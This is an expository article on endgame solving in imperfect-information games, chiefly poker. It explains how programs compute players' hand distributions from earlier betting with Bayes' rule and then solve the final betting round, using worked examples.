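# Endgame solving in imperfect-information games: beliefs computed from the play of earlier rounds

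## Hidden cards, equilibrium and the need to solve a game in parts

Endgame solving is a technique for playing games such as poker by computer. A program works out a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand, then solves a late stage again in much finer detail when play reaches it. In chess or checkers, it needs only the current position to do this. In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, so the program must first assign a probability to every hand that each player might hold. It usually does this by assuming a strategy for the earlier rounds and working out which hands would have led to the actions taken. How well the program then plays depends a good deal on that assumption.

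Nearly all the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. An *information set* is the set of all positions that a player cannot tell apart given what she has seen. A *public state* is everything that all the players have seen so far. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with dice. Two players each roll two dice, one in the open and one that only its owner sees. Suppose the open dice show a 4 and a 6, and the second player's hidden die is a 5. Her information set contains six positions, one for each value of her opponent's hidden die. The public state includes thirty-six positions, since an onlooker knows neither hidden die.

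A *strategy* assigns to each information set a probability for every legal action. These probabilities are the same at every position in the set, because the player does not know which position she is in. Often the best strategy mixes several actions at random, because predictable play can reveal a player's cards. For example, if a poker player bets only with strong hands, her opponent can fold weaker hands whenever she bets.

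### Equilibrium and exploitability in a small game

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a game called Coin Toss that a reader can solve by hand. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees it. She may sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 on average if it shows heads and costs her $0.50 if it shows tails. Or she may play on, in which case Player 2 has to guess the side. A right guess costs Player 1 a dollar and a wrong one earns her a dollar. (Player 2 may also forfeit, but never should.)

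Player 2 has a single information set with two positions in it, so his strategy comes down to one number, the probability *h* of guessing heads. If he always guesses heads, Player 1 sells when she sees heads and plays on when she sees tails, and averages $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she does the reverse and averages $0.25. For any *h* in between, playing on is worth 1 − 2*h* to her with heads and 2*h* − 1 with tails. She takes the better of selling and playing on in each case, so her average is

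½ [ max(0.5, 1 − 2*h*) + max(−0.5, 2*h* − 1) ],

which simplifies to the distance between *h* and one quarter. At *h* = ¼ she makes nothing on average, and Player 2 cannot push her any lower, because she can always average zero by selling every coin.

The choices that earn Player 1 the most against a given *h* are her *best response* to it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoff, which is zero in Coin Toss. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against it than against an equilibrium strategy. In Coin Toss, the exploitability of *h* is its distance from ¼, in dollars per game. Guessing by flipping a fair coin, for example, has an exploitability of 25 cents.

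Exploitability differs from the result of a match. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. Every throw breaks even on average against an equilibrium player, who mixes the three equally. Someone who always throws rock will therefore break even against that player, but will lose every round to an opponent who notices and plays paper.

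### Heads-up no-limit hold'em

The main test case is heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. In the version researchers use, each player starts every hand with $20,000 in chips. One puts in a forced bet of $50 (the small blind) and the other $100 (the big blind), and each receives two private cards. The players then take turns. A player may fold, giving up the chips in the middle (the pot), or call, matching what the opponent has put in. If there is nothing to match, she may check, which adds no chips. She may also bet more, by any amount up to her remaining chips. After this first round, the dealer turns three cards face up (the *flop*), and a second round of betting follows. A fourth card (the *turn*) opens a third round, and a fifth (the *river*) opens the last. If nobody has folded by the end, the players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. Researchers measure results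 in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, the average of the two blinds.

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted about 6.4 × 10^161 information sets in this game. Counting deals that differ only in which suit is which as the same still leaves 2.8 × 10^160. Much of that comes from the freedom to bet any whole number of dollars. With blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400, which are in the same proportion, the count drops to 1.4 × 10^48. In the larger game, the first three betting rounds together hold fewer than one in 10^14 of the information sets, and the rest are in the last round, the river. A program can therefore compute a careful strategy for the early rounds but has to limit its computation on the river.

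### Solving a simplified game first

Equilibria are usually computed with one of two methods. One is linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Given the complete game, with its payoffs and information sets, it returns an exact equilibrium. For Coin Toss, the program would choose *h* and Player 1's winnings with heads, *u*, and with tails, *v*, to minimize ½(*u* + *v*). The constraints are that *u* is at least 0.5 and at least 1 − 2*h*, and that *v* is at least −0.5 and at least 2*h* − 1. The answer is *h* = ¼. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) puts the limit of the method at games of around 10^8 positions.

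Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, takes the same description and returns an approximate equilibrium, and it reached about 10^14 positions by the same authors' estimate. The program plays against itself over many iterations, starting from random play. On each iteration it computes the *counterfactual value* of each action at every information set, which is what the player would expect to win by taking that action if she had played to reach this point. The action's *regret* for that iteration is its value minus the value of the current mix of actions. The program adds up each action's regrets over the iterations and sets the next mix in proportion to the positive totals. Three actions with totals of 3, 1 and −2 get probabilities of ¾, ¼ and 0. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that this kind of play leads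 to a Nash equilibrium. The program keeps the average strategy over all iterations, since the latest one may still be fluctuating.

CFR remains the standard tool. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, call one variant, which resets negative totals to zero, the "workhorse" of the field. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR as matrix operations and ran it on a graphics processor up to 3,413 times faster than a common C++ implementation ran on an ordinary processor. They add that this does not necessarily let anyone solve a larger game. Johanson calculated that plain CFR would need 10^138 yottabytes of memory for no-limit hold'em, so no plausible speed-up would make the full game solvable this way.

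Researchers shrink the game before solving it. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe the procedure in their *Science* article on Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. The simplified game, or *abstraction*, contains only a few bet sizes, because a bet of $100 differs little from one of $101. It also groups similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, so that they are played the same way. For the river, Libratus sorted 2.4 billion combinations of private and public cards into 1.25 million groups. Researchers then solve the abstraction with CFR, and the resulting strategy for the whole game is the *blueprint*.

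For years the strongest programs followed their blueprints to the end of every hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of four such programs, some of them among the best in the 2016 computer poker competition. Each could be beaten by more than 3,000 mbb/h, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The difference between the two flushes that the abstraction treats as one can decide who wins a large pot. Libratus therefore followed its blueprint only in the early rounds, where the abstraction was very detailed. From the third round on, and sometimes earlier, it built a finer abstraction of the rest of the game and solved that during play. More recent programs also solve during play. The agent that Provost and colleagues built does this, and it beat Slumbot, a strong program that looks up its strategy in a table, by 194 mbb/h.

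### What counts as an endgame

The part of the game that comes before the newly solved part is the *trunk*. Ganzfried and Sandholm keep the blueprint for the trunk and throw away the rest of it. In its place they solve whichever endgame the players actually reach. They define an endgame by three conditions:

1. Its positions are all positions of the original game.
2. If it contains a position, it contains every position that can follow directly.
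3. If it contains a position, it contains every other position in the same information set.

The first two conditions are enough for chess, but games with hidden information also need the third. In Coin Toss, the position "heads, and Player 1 has played on" fails the third condition on its own, because Player 2 cannot tell it from the same position with tails, so the subgame must include both.

An information set usually belongs to the player whose turn it is, so a boundary that keeps information sets whole could still separate two positions that the waiting player cannot tell apart. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, prevent this by requiring a part of the game to include every position that either player might confuse with one already in it. A part that meets this requirement is a *subgame*. An endgame is a subgame, in poker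 usually the last betting round, that the program solves to the end of the game. In hold'em, the sequence of bets and the face-up cards determine the subgame. On the river, with five cards face up, either player may hold any of 1,081 hands. The two hands cannot share a card, so an endgame starts from 1,070,190 possible deals, and neither player knows which is the actual one.

### Why backward induction fails

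A game without hidden information can be solved from the end by *backward induction*. A program works out who wins from each of the last decisions, replaces each position with that result, and moves one step back. This works because a chess position has one value under best play, however the pieces got there. It also saves a great deal of memory, because the program can solve a piece of the game, record its value and discard the rest. Researchers solved checkers, which has 5 × 10^20 positions, by dividing it in this way. Limit hold'em, a simpler form of poker with a fixed bet size, has fewer than 10^18, but it was still unsolved when Burch and colleagues wrote in 2013. The near-perfect solution that came later treated the game as a whole.

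The method fails in Coin Toss because Player 2's guess has no single value to carry back up the tree. If *p* is the probability that the coin shows heads, given that Player 1 has played on, then guessing heads earns Player 2 an average of 2*p* − 1 dollars and guessing tails earns 1 − 2*p*. If he knows *p*, the position is worth a dollar to him when *p* is 0 or 1 and nothing when *p* is ½. But *p* depends on how often Player 1 plays on with each side of the coin, which is part of her earlier strategy and cannot be worked out from the endgame alone.

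The dependence also runs in the other direction. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. One player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. In equilibrium she plays rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%, and each throw is worth zero to her. If a program solved the second player's reply and kept only the equilibrium value of each throw, it would have three zeros. By those values every mix of throws is equally good, even always throwing scissors, which loses to rock.

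Brown and Sandholm show a further complication by changing the payoffs when Player 1 *sells*, so that tails now gains $0.50 and heads loses $0.50. The guessing stage keeps the same positions and payoffs, but Player 2's best strategy in it changes from guessing heads a quarter of the time to guessing heads three quarters of the time. So the right play in one part of the game can depend on what a player could have earned in a part that nobody reached.

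Poker has all of these features on a much larger scale. Whether a player should call a big bet on the river depends on how often the opponent would have reached the river with a bluff, which depends on how she played the flop and the turn. Her play in those rounds depended on what she thought the player's own bets revealed. Moravčík and colleagues call this recursive reasoning, and because of it a program cannot calculate what to do from the current state of the table alone.

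Given a distribution over the hidden hands, solving a subgame is routine. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes the usual construction. A new chance move at the start of the subgame picks one of the positions that share the public state, each with probability proportional to how often it would occur if every player had followed the blueprint. The result is a complete game that linear programming or CFR can solve like any other. On the river, the program applies Bayes' rule to the blueprint's betting to get a weight for each of the million or so pairs of hands. The solution depends on these weights, which no player can observe. The opponent may not follow the blueprint, and even correct weights do not always make the solution safe to play.

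## Computing each player's hand distribution from earlier play

Suppose two players have reached the river, and both know the five face-up cards and the betting so far. A program also has a blueprint, which gives the probability of each action with each hand. For any pair of hidden hands, the program can compute how likely the pair was to be dealt and how likely the players were to bet as they did with those hands. It gives more weight to pairs that make the observed betting more likely.

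### The formula

Let *a* be Player 1's hand, *b* Player 2's hand and *S* the public state. The probability that the deck deals these hands and play then reaches *S* is

*c*(*a*, *b*) × *r*₁(*a*) × *r*₂(*b*).

The first factor belongs to chance. It is the probability of dealing the two hands and the face-up cards. The second, *r*₁(*a*), is Player 1's *reach probability*, the product of the probabilities that the blueprint gives to each of her actions so far when she holds *a*. The third is the same for Player 2. Bayes' rule divides the product by its sum over all pairs of hands, so that the results add up to one:

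Pr(*a*, *b* | *S*) = *c*(*a*, *b*) *r*₁(*a*) *r*₂(*b*) / Σ *c*(*a*′, *b*′) *r*₁(*a*′) *r*₂(*b*′).

In *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023) state the product for any number of players, with one factor per player and one for chance.

The probability of a whole hand of poker is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each of which is a move by chance, Player 1 or Player 2. Player 1 cannot see Player 2's cards *b* and can infer something about them only from her own cards *a* and from public events such as his bets. The probability of each of her actions therefore does not depend on *b*. The same holds for Player 2 with the roles reversed. Multiplying the probabilities of each player's own actions gives one number for each hand that player could hold.

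In hold'em, chance's factor *c* is the same constant for any two hands that share no card with each other or with the board, because all such pairs are equally likely to be dealt. It is zero for all other pairs. The constant cancels when the program divides by the sum.

On the river, a program can therefore store the distribution over 1,070,190 deals as two lists of 1,081 numbers. Most distributions over deals lack this product form, so no pair of strategies can produce them. For example, strategies cannot make the players tend to both hold strong hands or both hold weak hands, beyond any correlation that arises because the players cannot hold the same card.

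The reach probabilities in a list need not add up to one, so they form a distribution only after each is divided by the total. If a player would have taken the observed actions with every hand, each entry in her list is 1 and the total is 1,081. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) gives a similar warning about reach probabilities that leave out one player's own actions. In rock-paper-scissors with a secret first throw, leaving out the first player's choice gives rock, paper and scissors a reach of 1 each, which add up to 3.

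### A worked example

Say that Player 2 can hold 100 combinations of two cards that do not clash with the board: 20 strong, 50 medium and 30 weak. He called a bet on the flop and then bet the turn himself. The blueprint gives these probabilities:

| Hands | Combinations | Calls the flop | Bets the turn | Weight | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.32 |
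| Weak | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.20 |

A strong hand has a reach probability of 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the 20 strong hands have a total weight of 18. The weights of all his possible hands sum to 37.5, and dividing each weight by that total gives his *range*, the probability distribution over the hands he may hold. Strong hands made up 20% of his range before any betting and now make up 48%.

The order of the calculation makes no difference. After the flop call alone, the weights are 20, 40 and 15, and the range is 0.27, 0.53 and 0.20. The turn bet then multiplies those weights by 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. The share of weak hands stays at 0.20 because they bet the turn half the time, as does the whole range. A hand's share rises only when it takes the observed action more often than the range does on average.

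Player 1 can also condition on her own cards. Given that she holds *a*, the probability that Player 2 holds *b* is *r*₂(*b*) divided by the sum of *r*₂ over all hands that share no card with *a*. Her own reach probability cancels because it is the same in every term. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) proves this as a lemma.

Her cards still matter because he cannot hold them. If she holds an ace, for example, he can hold only three of the six possible pairs of aces. Suppose her two cards rule out 6 of the 20 strong combinations and none of the others. The weight of the strong hands falls to 14 × 0.9 = 12.6, the total weight falls to 32.1, and the probabilities in his range become about 0.39, 0.37 and 0.23. If her hand beats everything except the strong hands, her chance of having the best hand rises from 52% to 61%, even though the betting is the same.

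The solver must use the joint distribution over both players' hands, as it would appear to an onlooker who sees neither hand. Player 1's view alone is not enough to compute Player 2's best play, because he does not know her cards. The joint distribution depends on her reach probabilities as much as on his.

### Shared cards make the ranges dependent

Because of chance's factor, the joint distribution is not simply the product of two separate ranges. A three-card deck shows how much this can matter. Each player gets one card from a queen, a king and an ace. Player 1 checks whatever she holds. Player 2 then always bets with the ace, bets half the time with the king and never bets with the queen.

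If he bets, four deals remain possible. In two of them he holds the ace, against her queen or king, and these have weight 1. In the other two he holds the king, against her queen or ace, and these have weight ½. Adding the weights for each of her cards and dividing by the total gives a probability of ½ that she holds the queen, ⅓ the king and ⅙ the ace. She plays the same way with all three cards, but his bet halves the chance that she holds the ace, because he probably holds it himself.

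A program that treated the ranges as independent would assign a probability of ⅓ to each of her cards, ⅔ to his holding the ace and ⅓ to his holding the king. It would then put a third of the probability on deals in which both players hold the same card.

Papers use the word "range" differently. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) starts from the joint distribution over both hands and computes a player's range by summing over the other player's cards, which gives ½, ⅓ and ⅙ here. Solinas and colleagues use the word for the list of reach probabilities itself, which is 1, 1 and 1. To rebuild the joint distribution, a program should multiply the lists of reach probabilities and remove the impossible deals. Multiplying the summed ranges instead would count the effect of shared cards twice, because those ranges already reflect it. Here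 it would give queen against ace a probability of 3/7 instead of the correct ⅓.

In hold'em the effect is smaller but not negligible. On the river, a given hand shares at least one card with 91 of the 1,081 possible hands, counting itself, which leaves 990 that the opponent can hold. About 8% of all pairs of hands are therefore impossible. These pairs carry a larger share of the weight when both players' ranges concentrate on the same few cards, for example when both have bet as if they held an ace.

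*Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (2016) generated 100,000 random poker endgames for a learning experiment. Drawing a uniform distribution for each player separately gives the wrong game, because it ignores that two players cannot hold the same card. The paper still drew the two distributions separately, but multiplied them only for pairs of hands with no card in common and rescaled the results to sum to one.

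### The first solvers

Programs used Bayes' rule in this way long before they handled shared cards properly. Jackson (2014), in *A Time and Space Efficient Algorithm*, calls the method the "standard approach" and finds it as early as 2003, in work by Billings and colleagues that led to the poker program Sparbot. The program keeps both players' strategies fixed outside the part it re-solves, so this step needs memory and computing time only in proportion to the size of that part.

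GS1 (2006), by Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm, played the first two betting rounds of limit hold'em from a precomputed strategy. It then updated the probability of each hand from the betting and the face-up cards, and solved the last two rounds during the game. To solve the first two rounds separately, its designers had to assign a value to every hand that continued to the turn, which they did by assuming that nobody would bet again.

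That assumption affected the ranges. Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*, note that it left GS1 vulnerable to slow-playing, which means acting weak early with a strong hand to win more later. It also made GS1 unlikely to slow-play. If betting ends on the flop, a player gains little by waiting, so a strategy computed for that game will seldom check its best hands. Applying Bayes' rule to such a strategy gives strong hands too little weight after a flop with no bets.

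Their next program, GS2, solved the first three rounds in advance and estimated what would happen in the fourth, the river. To make this estimate, Gilpin and Sandholm recorded 343,513 games that Sparbot played against itself and measured how often it took each river action with hands of a given strength. They left out the earlier betting because splitting the data by betting history would have required far more games. Solving the three-round game took six days and 70 gigabytes of memory, but GS2 used only the strategies for the first two rounds. Once the turn card appeared, it computed each player's hand distribution by applying Bayes' rule to those strategies and the observed betting, then solved the last two rounds, usually in under a minute.

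GS2's ranges did not depend on GS1's assumption that betting stops after the flop, but they were coarse. Its precomputed strategy grouped the 1,326 possible starting hands into 15 classes and the hands on the flop into 225. Hands in the same classes on both rounds had the same reach probability, even if a good player would have played them differently.

GS2 won 44 of 50 series of 1,000 hands against a version of itself that lacked the river estimates. This is good evidence that the estimates helped, though the average margin was under a hundredth of a small bet per hand. The experiment does not separate the estimates' effect on the ranges from their effect on play in the first two rounds.

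Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that GS1 and GS2 both treated the two players' ranges as independent. In the worked example, a program that did this would use 0.48 for the strong hands, but the correct figure for a player with those two cards was 0.39.

### One lookup per hand

The shortcut was meant to save time. Computing the joint distribution directly means going through every pair of hands and looking up how likely the blueprint was to produce the observed betting with that pair. If each player can hold *n* hands, the number of lookups grows with *n*², and each one reads several entries, one per action, from what Ganzfried and Sandholm describe as a "massive binary strategy file". They judged that on the river, where *n* is 1,081, this step would take longer than everything else in their program and make solving during play impossible.

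Their own method does it as follows:

1. Go through the 1,081 hands that do not clash with the board. For each, look up the probability that Player 1 would have bet as she did with that hand, and the probability that Player 2 would have bet as he did. Store the results in two lists.
2. Rescale each list to sum to one.
3. For every pair of hands, check a table that marks which hands share a card. If they share none, multiply the two entries. Otherwise, write zero.
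4. Rescale all the products to sum to one.

This is the Bayes formula in factored form. The program makes 2,162 lookups, and this number grows with *n*. Looking up both hands for every possible deal would take 990 times as many, because the program would look up each hand again for each of the 990 hands the other player might hold. Step 3 still runs through more than a million pairs, but each pair needs only one read from a table in memory and at most one multiplication. The program builds that table before the match, and the table covers all 1,326 two-card hands, so it works for any board.

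Ganzfried and Sandholm give timings for one hand, in which their program held the eight of diamonds and the ten of hearts. It raised before the flop, called a re-raise, and checked the flop. On the turn it bet $375 into a pot of $1,500 and was called. By the river it had no made hand. Computing the joint distribution took 0.433 of the 6.985 seconds the whole procedure took. If lookups accounted for most of the 0.433 seconds, doing them pair by pair would have taken around seven minutes. The poker competition for such programs allowed an average of seven seconds per hand.

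According to the blueprint, the opponent would never have played this way with anything worse than the program's own cards, so the program had no chance of winning at showdown. An opponent with the program's two cards, however, would have won about a third of the time against the range the blueprint gave the program.

### Whose strategy goes into the formula

The lookups for both players use the same blueprint. This is nearly accurate for the program's own hands, since it has followed the blueprint up to that point. The opponent's actual strategy is unknown, so the program uses the one it computed for her seat when it solved the abstraction. This amounts to assuming that she would have played each of her possible hands as the program would have in her place.

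The formula computes a range from the blueprint's betting frequencies, not from a player's own habits, so it assigns a cautious player and a reckless one the same range if they make the same bets. Suppose the player in the worked example actually bets the turn with all his weak hands instead of half of them. Their weight is then 15 out of a total of 45, so weak hands make up a third of his range, while the share computed from the blueprint is a fifth. An opponent who called too rarely because of the lower figure would lose money to his bluffs.

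The formula can be slightly wrong even about the program's own play. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, describes Claudico, a program that lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands that year. In the early rounds, Claudico rounded small action probabilities in its blueprint down to zero before choosing an action, but it computed the river ranges from the unrounded probabilities. Ganzfried admits that this "may seem somewhat strange", but explains that rounding can remove most hands from a range. If only one hand were left, the solver would treat the opponent as knowing exactly what Claudico held, and Claudico would have to play very conservatively.

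In the worked example, a rule that rounded 0.3 down to zero would delete all 50 medium combinations. Keeping a little weight on hands that the program would not actually have played this way makes the solution less brittle. Ganzfried also thought that the inaccuracy cost little, since the range assumed for the opponent was bound to differ from her real one anyway. (Rounding the other way, to zero for every hand, would leave nothing to divide by. The same happens when an opponent makes a bet that the blueprint never makes.)

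The method still includes this assumption in 2026. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) call a subgame that starts from this distribution the Bayesian gadget game.

Since the factors are separate, a program can also drop some of them. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) records one number for chance and one reach probability per player for every position at which a subgame can begin. It then weights the positions by chance and by the reach of the player whose strategy it is solving for, leaving out the opponents' reach probabilities.

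## Solving the last betting round with those distributions as input

On the river, only the betting is left to solve. The solver takes as input the joint distribution over hands, the pot size, each player's remaining chips and a list of allowed bets. The equilibrium can depend heavily on the distribution. One case is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A river bet worked out by hand

Say the pot is 1 and Player 2 has checked. Player 1 has an unbeatable hand with probability *v* and a worthless one otherwise. Player 2's hand beats only the worthless one. Player 1 can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 1, in which case Player 2 must call or fold. Both players know *v*, but Player 2 does not know which hand Player 1 has.

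Count what Player 1 takes from this point on, including the pot. A check earns her 1 with the strong hand and nothing with the weak one. A bet earns her 1 if he folds. If he calls, she gains 2 with the strong hand and loses 1 with the weak one. So if he calls with probability *c*, a bet is worth 1 + *c* with the strong hand, which is never worse than checking. With the weak hand it is worth 1 − 2*c*, so she should bluff only if *c* is below one half. Her best response earns

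*v*(1 + *c*) + (1 − *v*) max(0, 1 − 2*c*).

For *c* up to ½, this simplifies to 1 − (2 − 3*v*)*c*. Above ½ it is *v*(1 + *c*), which rises with *c*. Player 2 chooses *c* to minimize her earnings. If *v* is below ⅔, her earnings fall until *c* reaches ½ and then rise, so he calls half the time and she earns 1.5*v*. If *v* is above ⅔, her earnings always rise with *c*, so he always folds and she takes the whole pot.

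When he calls, he loses 1 to a strong hand and gains 2 from a bluff, so he breaks even if she bets two strong hands for every bluff. For *v* below ⅔, she therefore bets all her strong hands and bluffs with one weak hand for every two strong ones. At *v* = ⅔, this uses all her weak hands. Above ⅔, she has too few weak hands for him to break even by calling, so she bets every hand.

| *v* | Weak hands Player 1 bets | Player 2 calls | Player 1 earns | Cost to Player 2 of always folding | Cost to Player 2 of calling half the time |
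|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.35 |

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve the game for any bet size. If the pot is 1 and the bet is *b*, Player 1 bluffs *b*/(1 + *b*) times for each strong hand, and Player 2 calls with probability 1/(1 + *b*). Player 2 always folds to a bet once *v* reaches (1 + *b*)/(1 + 2*b*). For a bet of 2 that threshold is 0.6, and for very large bets it approaches ½. Bigger bets also earn more. At *v* = 0.4 Player 1 makes 0.60 with a bet of 1 and 0.67 with a bet of 2, so the answer also depends on which bet sizes a solver allows.

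### What a wrong range costs

Suppose Player 2 believes that *v* is 0.7 when it is really 0.4. He folds to every bet, so Player 1 can bet every hand and win the whole pot. Correct play would have held her to 0.6 pots, so his mistake costs him 0.4. If he instead believes that *v* is 0.4 when it is really 0.7, he calls half the time. Her strong hands then earn 1.5 pots each, and she averages 1.05 instead of 1, so his mistake costs him only 0.05.

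The two costs differ because 0.4 is much further from ⅔ than 0.7 is. An error that crosses ⅔ in either direction costs him 1.5 times the distance between the true *v* and ⅔. An error that stays on one side of ⅔ costs him nothing. If he believes *v* is 0.2 and it is really 0.6, he still calls half the time, which is correct.

Player 1 collects the 0.4 only if she departs from the equilibrium for *v* = 0.4. If she keeps to it and bluffs with only a third of her weak hands, she earns 0.4 from strong hands and 0.2 from bluffs against someone who always folds, which is the same 0.6 she would get against correct play. A program could therefore use badly wrong ranges for thousands of hands with no sign of it in its results, provided its opponents do not bluff more than they should.

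The bettor needs the right *v* as well. Suppose she bluffs with a third of her weak hands, which is correct for *v* = 0.4, but strong hands make up only 0.3 of her range. She then bets with strong hands 0.3 of the time and bluffs 0.23 of the time, which is too often. Against an opponent who always calls, her expected winnings are about 0.37 instead of 0.45. A program runs this risk if, like Claudico, it plays the early rounds somewhat differently from the strategy it uses to compute its own range.

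At exactly *v* = ⅔, her best response earns 1 whether he never calls, calls half the time or does anything in between. All of these are equilibrium strategies, so a solver may return any of them. They are not equally safe if *v* is slightly off, because calling half the time loses nothing if the true value is lower, while always folding loses nothing if it is higher.

Something similar happens after bets that a good player would not make. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) proves that if Player 1 may bet any amount up to 2, she bets the full 2 in every equilibrium. Against a bet of 1, Player 2 may then call with any probability between ½ and ⅔ in equilibrium. Ferguson and Ferguson give the same range, taken from an unpublished 1976 paper by Cutler. They add that calling a little more than half the time gains against every player who makes such small bets. Nothing in an equilibrium solver's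 objective favors that reply over the others.

### Where *v* comes from

Ferguson and Ferguson give an example from the last round of five-card stud, when each player has four cards face up and one hidden. One player shows 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the other shows a pair of kings. The first player wins only if the hidden card is a 4 or a 9. Of the 44 cards an onlooker cannot see, 8 are 4s or 9s, which gives a probability of 18%. But the players have already bet for three rounds, and the first player might well have folded earlier unless the hidden card helped. Ferguson and Ferguson call the probability given that betting "an extraordinarily complex entity", and say it would be remarkable if both players arrived at the same value, although the model requires it.

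They also solve the game with two rounds of betting, where the effect of earlier play can be calculated exactly. Let the pot be 1, the first bet 1 and, after a call, the second bet 3, so that both bets match the pot. If at most 4/9 of her hands are strong, Player 1 bets all her strong hands in the first round, plus 1.25 weak hands for each of them. By Bayes' rule, strong hands then make up 1/(1 + 1.25), or 4/9, of her hands in the last round. She bets all her strong hands again, along with two fifths of the remaining weak hands, which is once more half a bluff per strong hand.

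The 4/9 does not depend on how many strong hands she had to start with. A player dealt one strong hand in ten and a player dealt one in a thousand reach the last round with the same range, because the second bluffs much less often in the first round. But if she never bluffed in the first round, every hand in her range is strong, and an opponent who still calls half the time loses half the pot on average. The rules and cards are the same in both situations, and only her earlier strategy differs.

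Real ranges also contain hands of medium strength, so the change is more gradual than a jump at ⅔. Under a common guideline among players, the minimum defense frequency, the caller calls often enough that a worthless hand gains nothing by bluffing. Against a pot-sized bet, that means calling half the time. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) compares this guideline with the optimal calling frequency in 100,000 random games with a pot-sized bet. The optimal frequency falls as the bettor's range gets stronger relative to the caller's, and it is below the guideline when the bettor's range is much stronger.

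### Grouping hands by their chances against the actual range

Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2015 solver solves the last betting round (the river) of hold'em, where each player may hold any of 1,081 hands and can choose among many bets and raises. It first computes the joint distribution of the players' hands, using one strategy lookup per hand for each player. The full river game is too big for linear programming, so the program merges similar hands.

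To decide which hands are similar, the program computes each hand's *equity*, the probability that it wins at showdown plus half the probability that it ties. For a Player 1 hand *a*, it adds the joint probabilities of all pairs (*a*, *b*) in which *a* beats Player 2's hand *b* and half the joint probabilities of the pairs that tie, then divides by the total probability of all pairs that include *a*. The joint distribution excludes pairs that share a card, so the equity accounts for the fact that one player's cards are unavailable to the other. The program does the same for Player 2's hands against Player 1's range.

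Earlier programs built their groups of hands before play began, without knowing the betting, so they had to group hands by how well they did against an opponent equally likely to hold any hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm point out that an opponent who has called large bets throughout is very unlikely to hold a weak hand.

If an opponent's range contains only flushes and missed draws, any pair that beats the missed draws and loses to the flushes is in Player 2's position in the example above. It hardly matters whether the pair is sixes or kings. A program that groups hands by their strength against random hands puts sixes and kings far apart, because kings beat many hands that this opponent does not have. If the program instead measures strength against the opponent's actual range, it groups them together and can use the groups it saves for hands whose differences matter.

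A single number works well for this on the river because no more cards will come. Hands have a fixed order of strength, so if two of them have the same equity against the same range, no hand in that range can fall between them. The exception is card removal. A slightly better hand may contain a card that the opponent needs for her bluffs, and having fewer bluffs to beat may cancel out the equity it gains from being stronger. The program would then treat the two hands alike, though they should respond differently to a bet.

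Ganzfried and Sandholm's program groups hands by cutting the range of equities into intervals of equal width and dropping the empty ones. They decided against k-means, which many poker programs use to find clusters with little spread around their centers. If many hands had an equity of 0.775, many others 0.772, and only a few 0.2 or 0.3, k-means would probably separate the first two values and group the last two together. The very best hands, those with an equity of at least 0.99 in the main experiments, get their own group. The groups, and even the number of groups, can differ between the two players.

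The solver uses fewer, coarser groups when it considers more bets. Before any match, the designers listed the allowed bets and raises for every combination of pot and stack size that could come up. During play the program uses the list for the true pot and stacks, even if it misread an earlier bet. The lists for large pots contain more sizes because more money is at stake and because short stacks leave less room for raises, which makes the game smaller. To get the number of groups, the program divides a fixed budget, 7,500 in the experiments, by the number of possible betting sequences.

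The last step solves the betting round exactly by linear programming. For each pair of hand groups, the program sums the joint distribution over all the hands in the pair, which gives the probability that the two players hold hands from those groups. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then finds an equilibrium. Exactness matters because an iterative method can stop too far from equilibrium. For this reason, one earlier no-limit program could be beaten by 800 mbb/h inside its own simplified game, which is more than a player loses by folding every hand.

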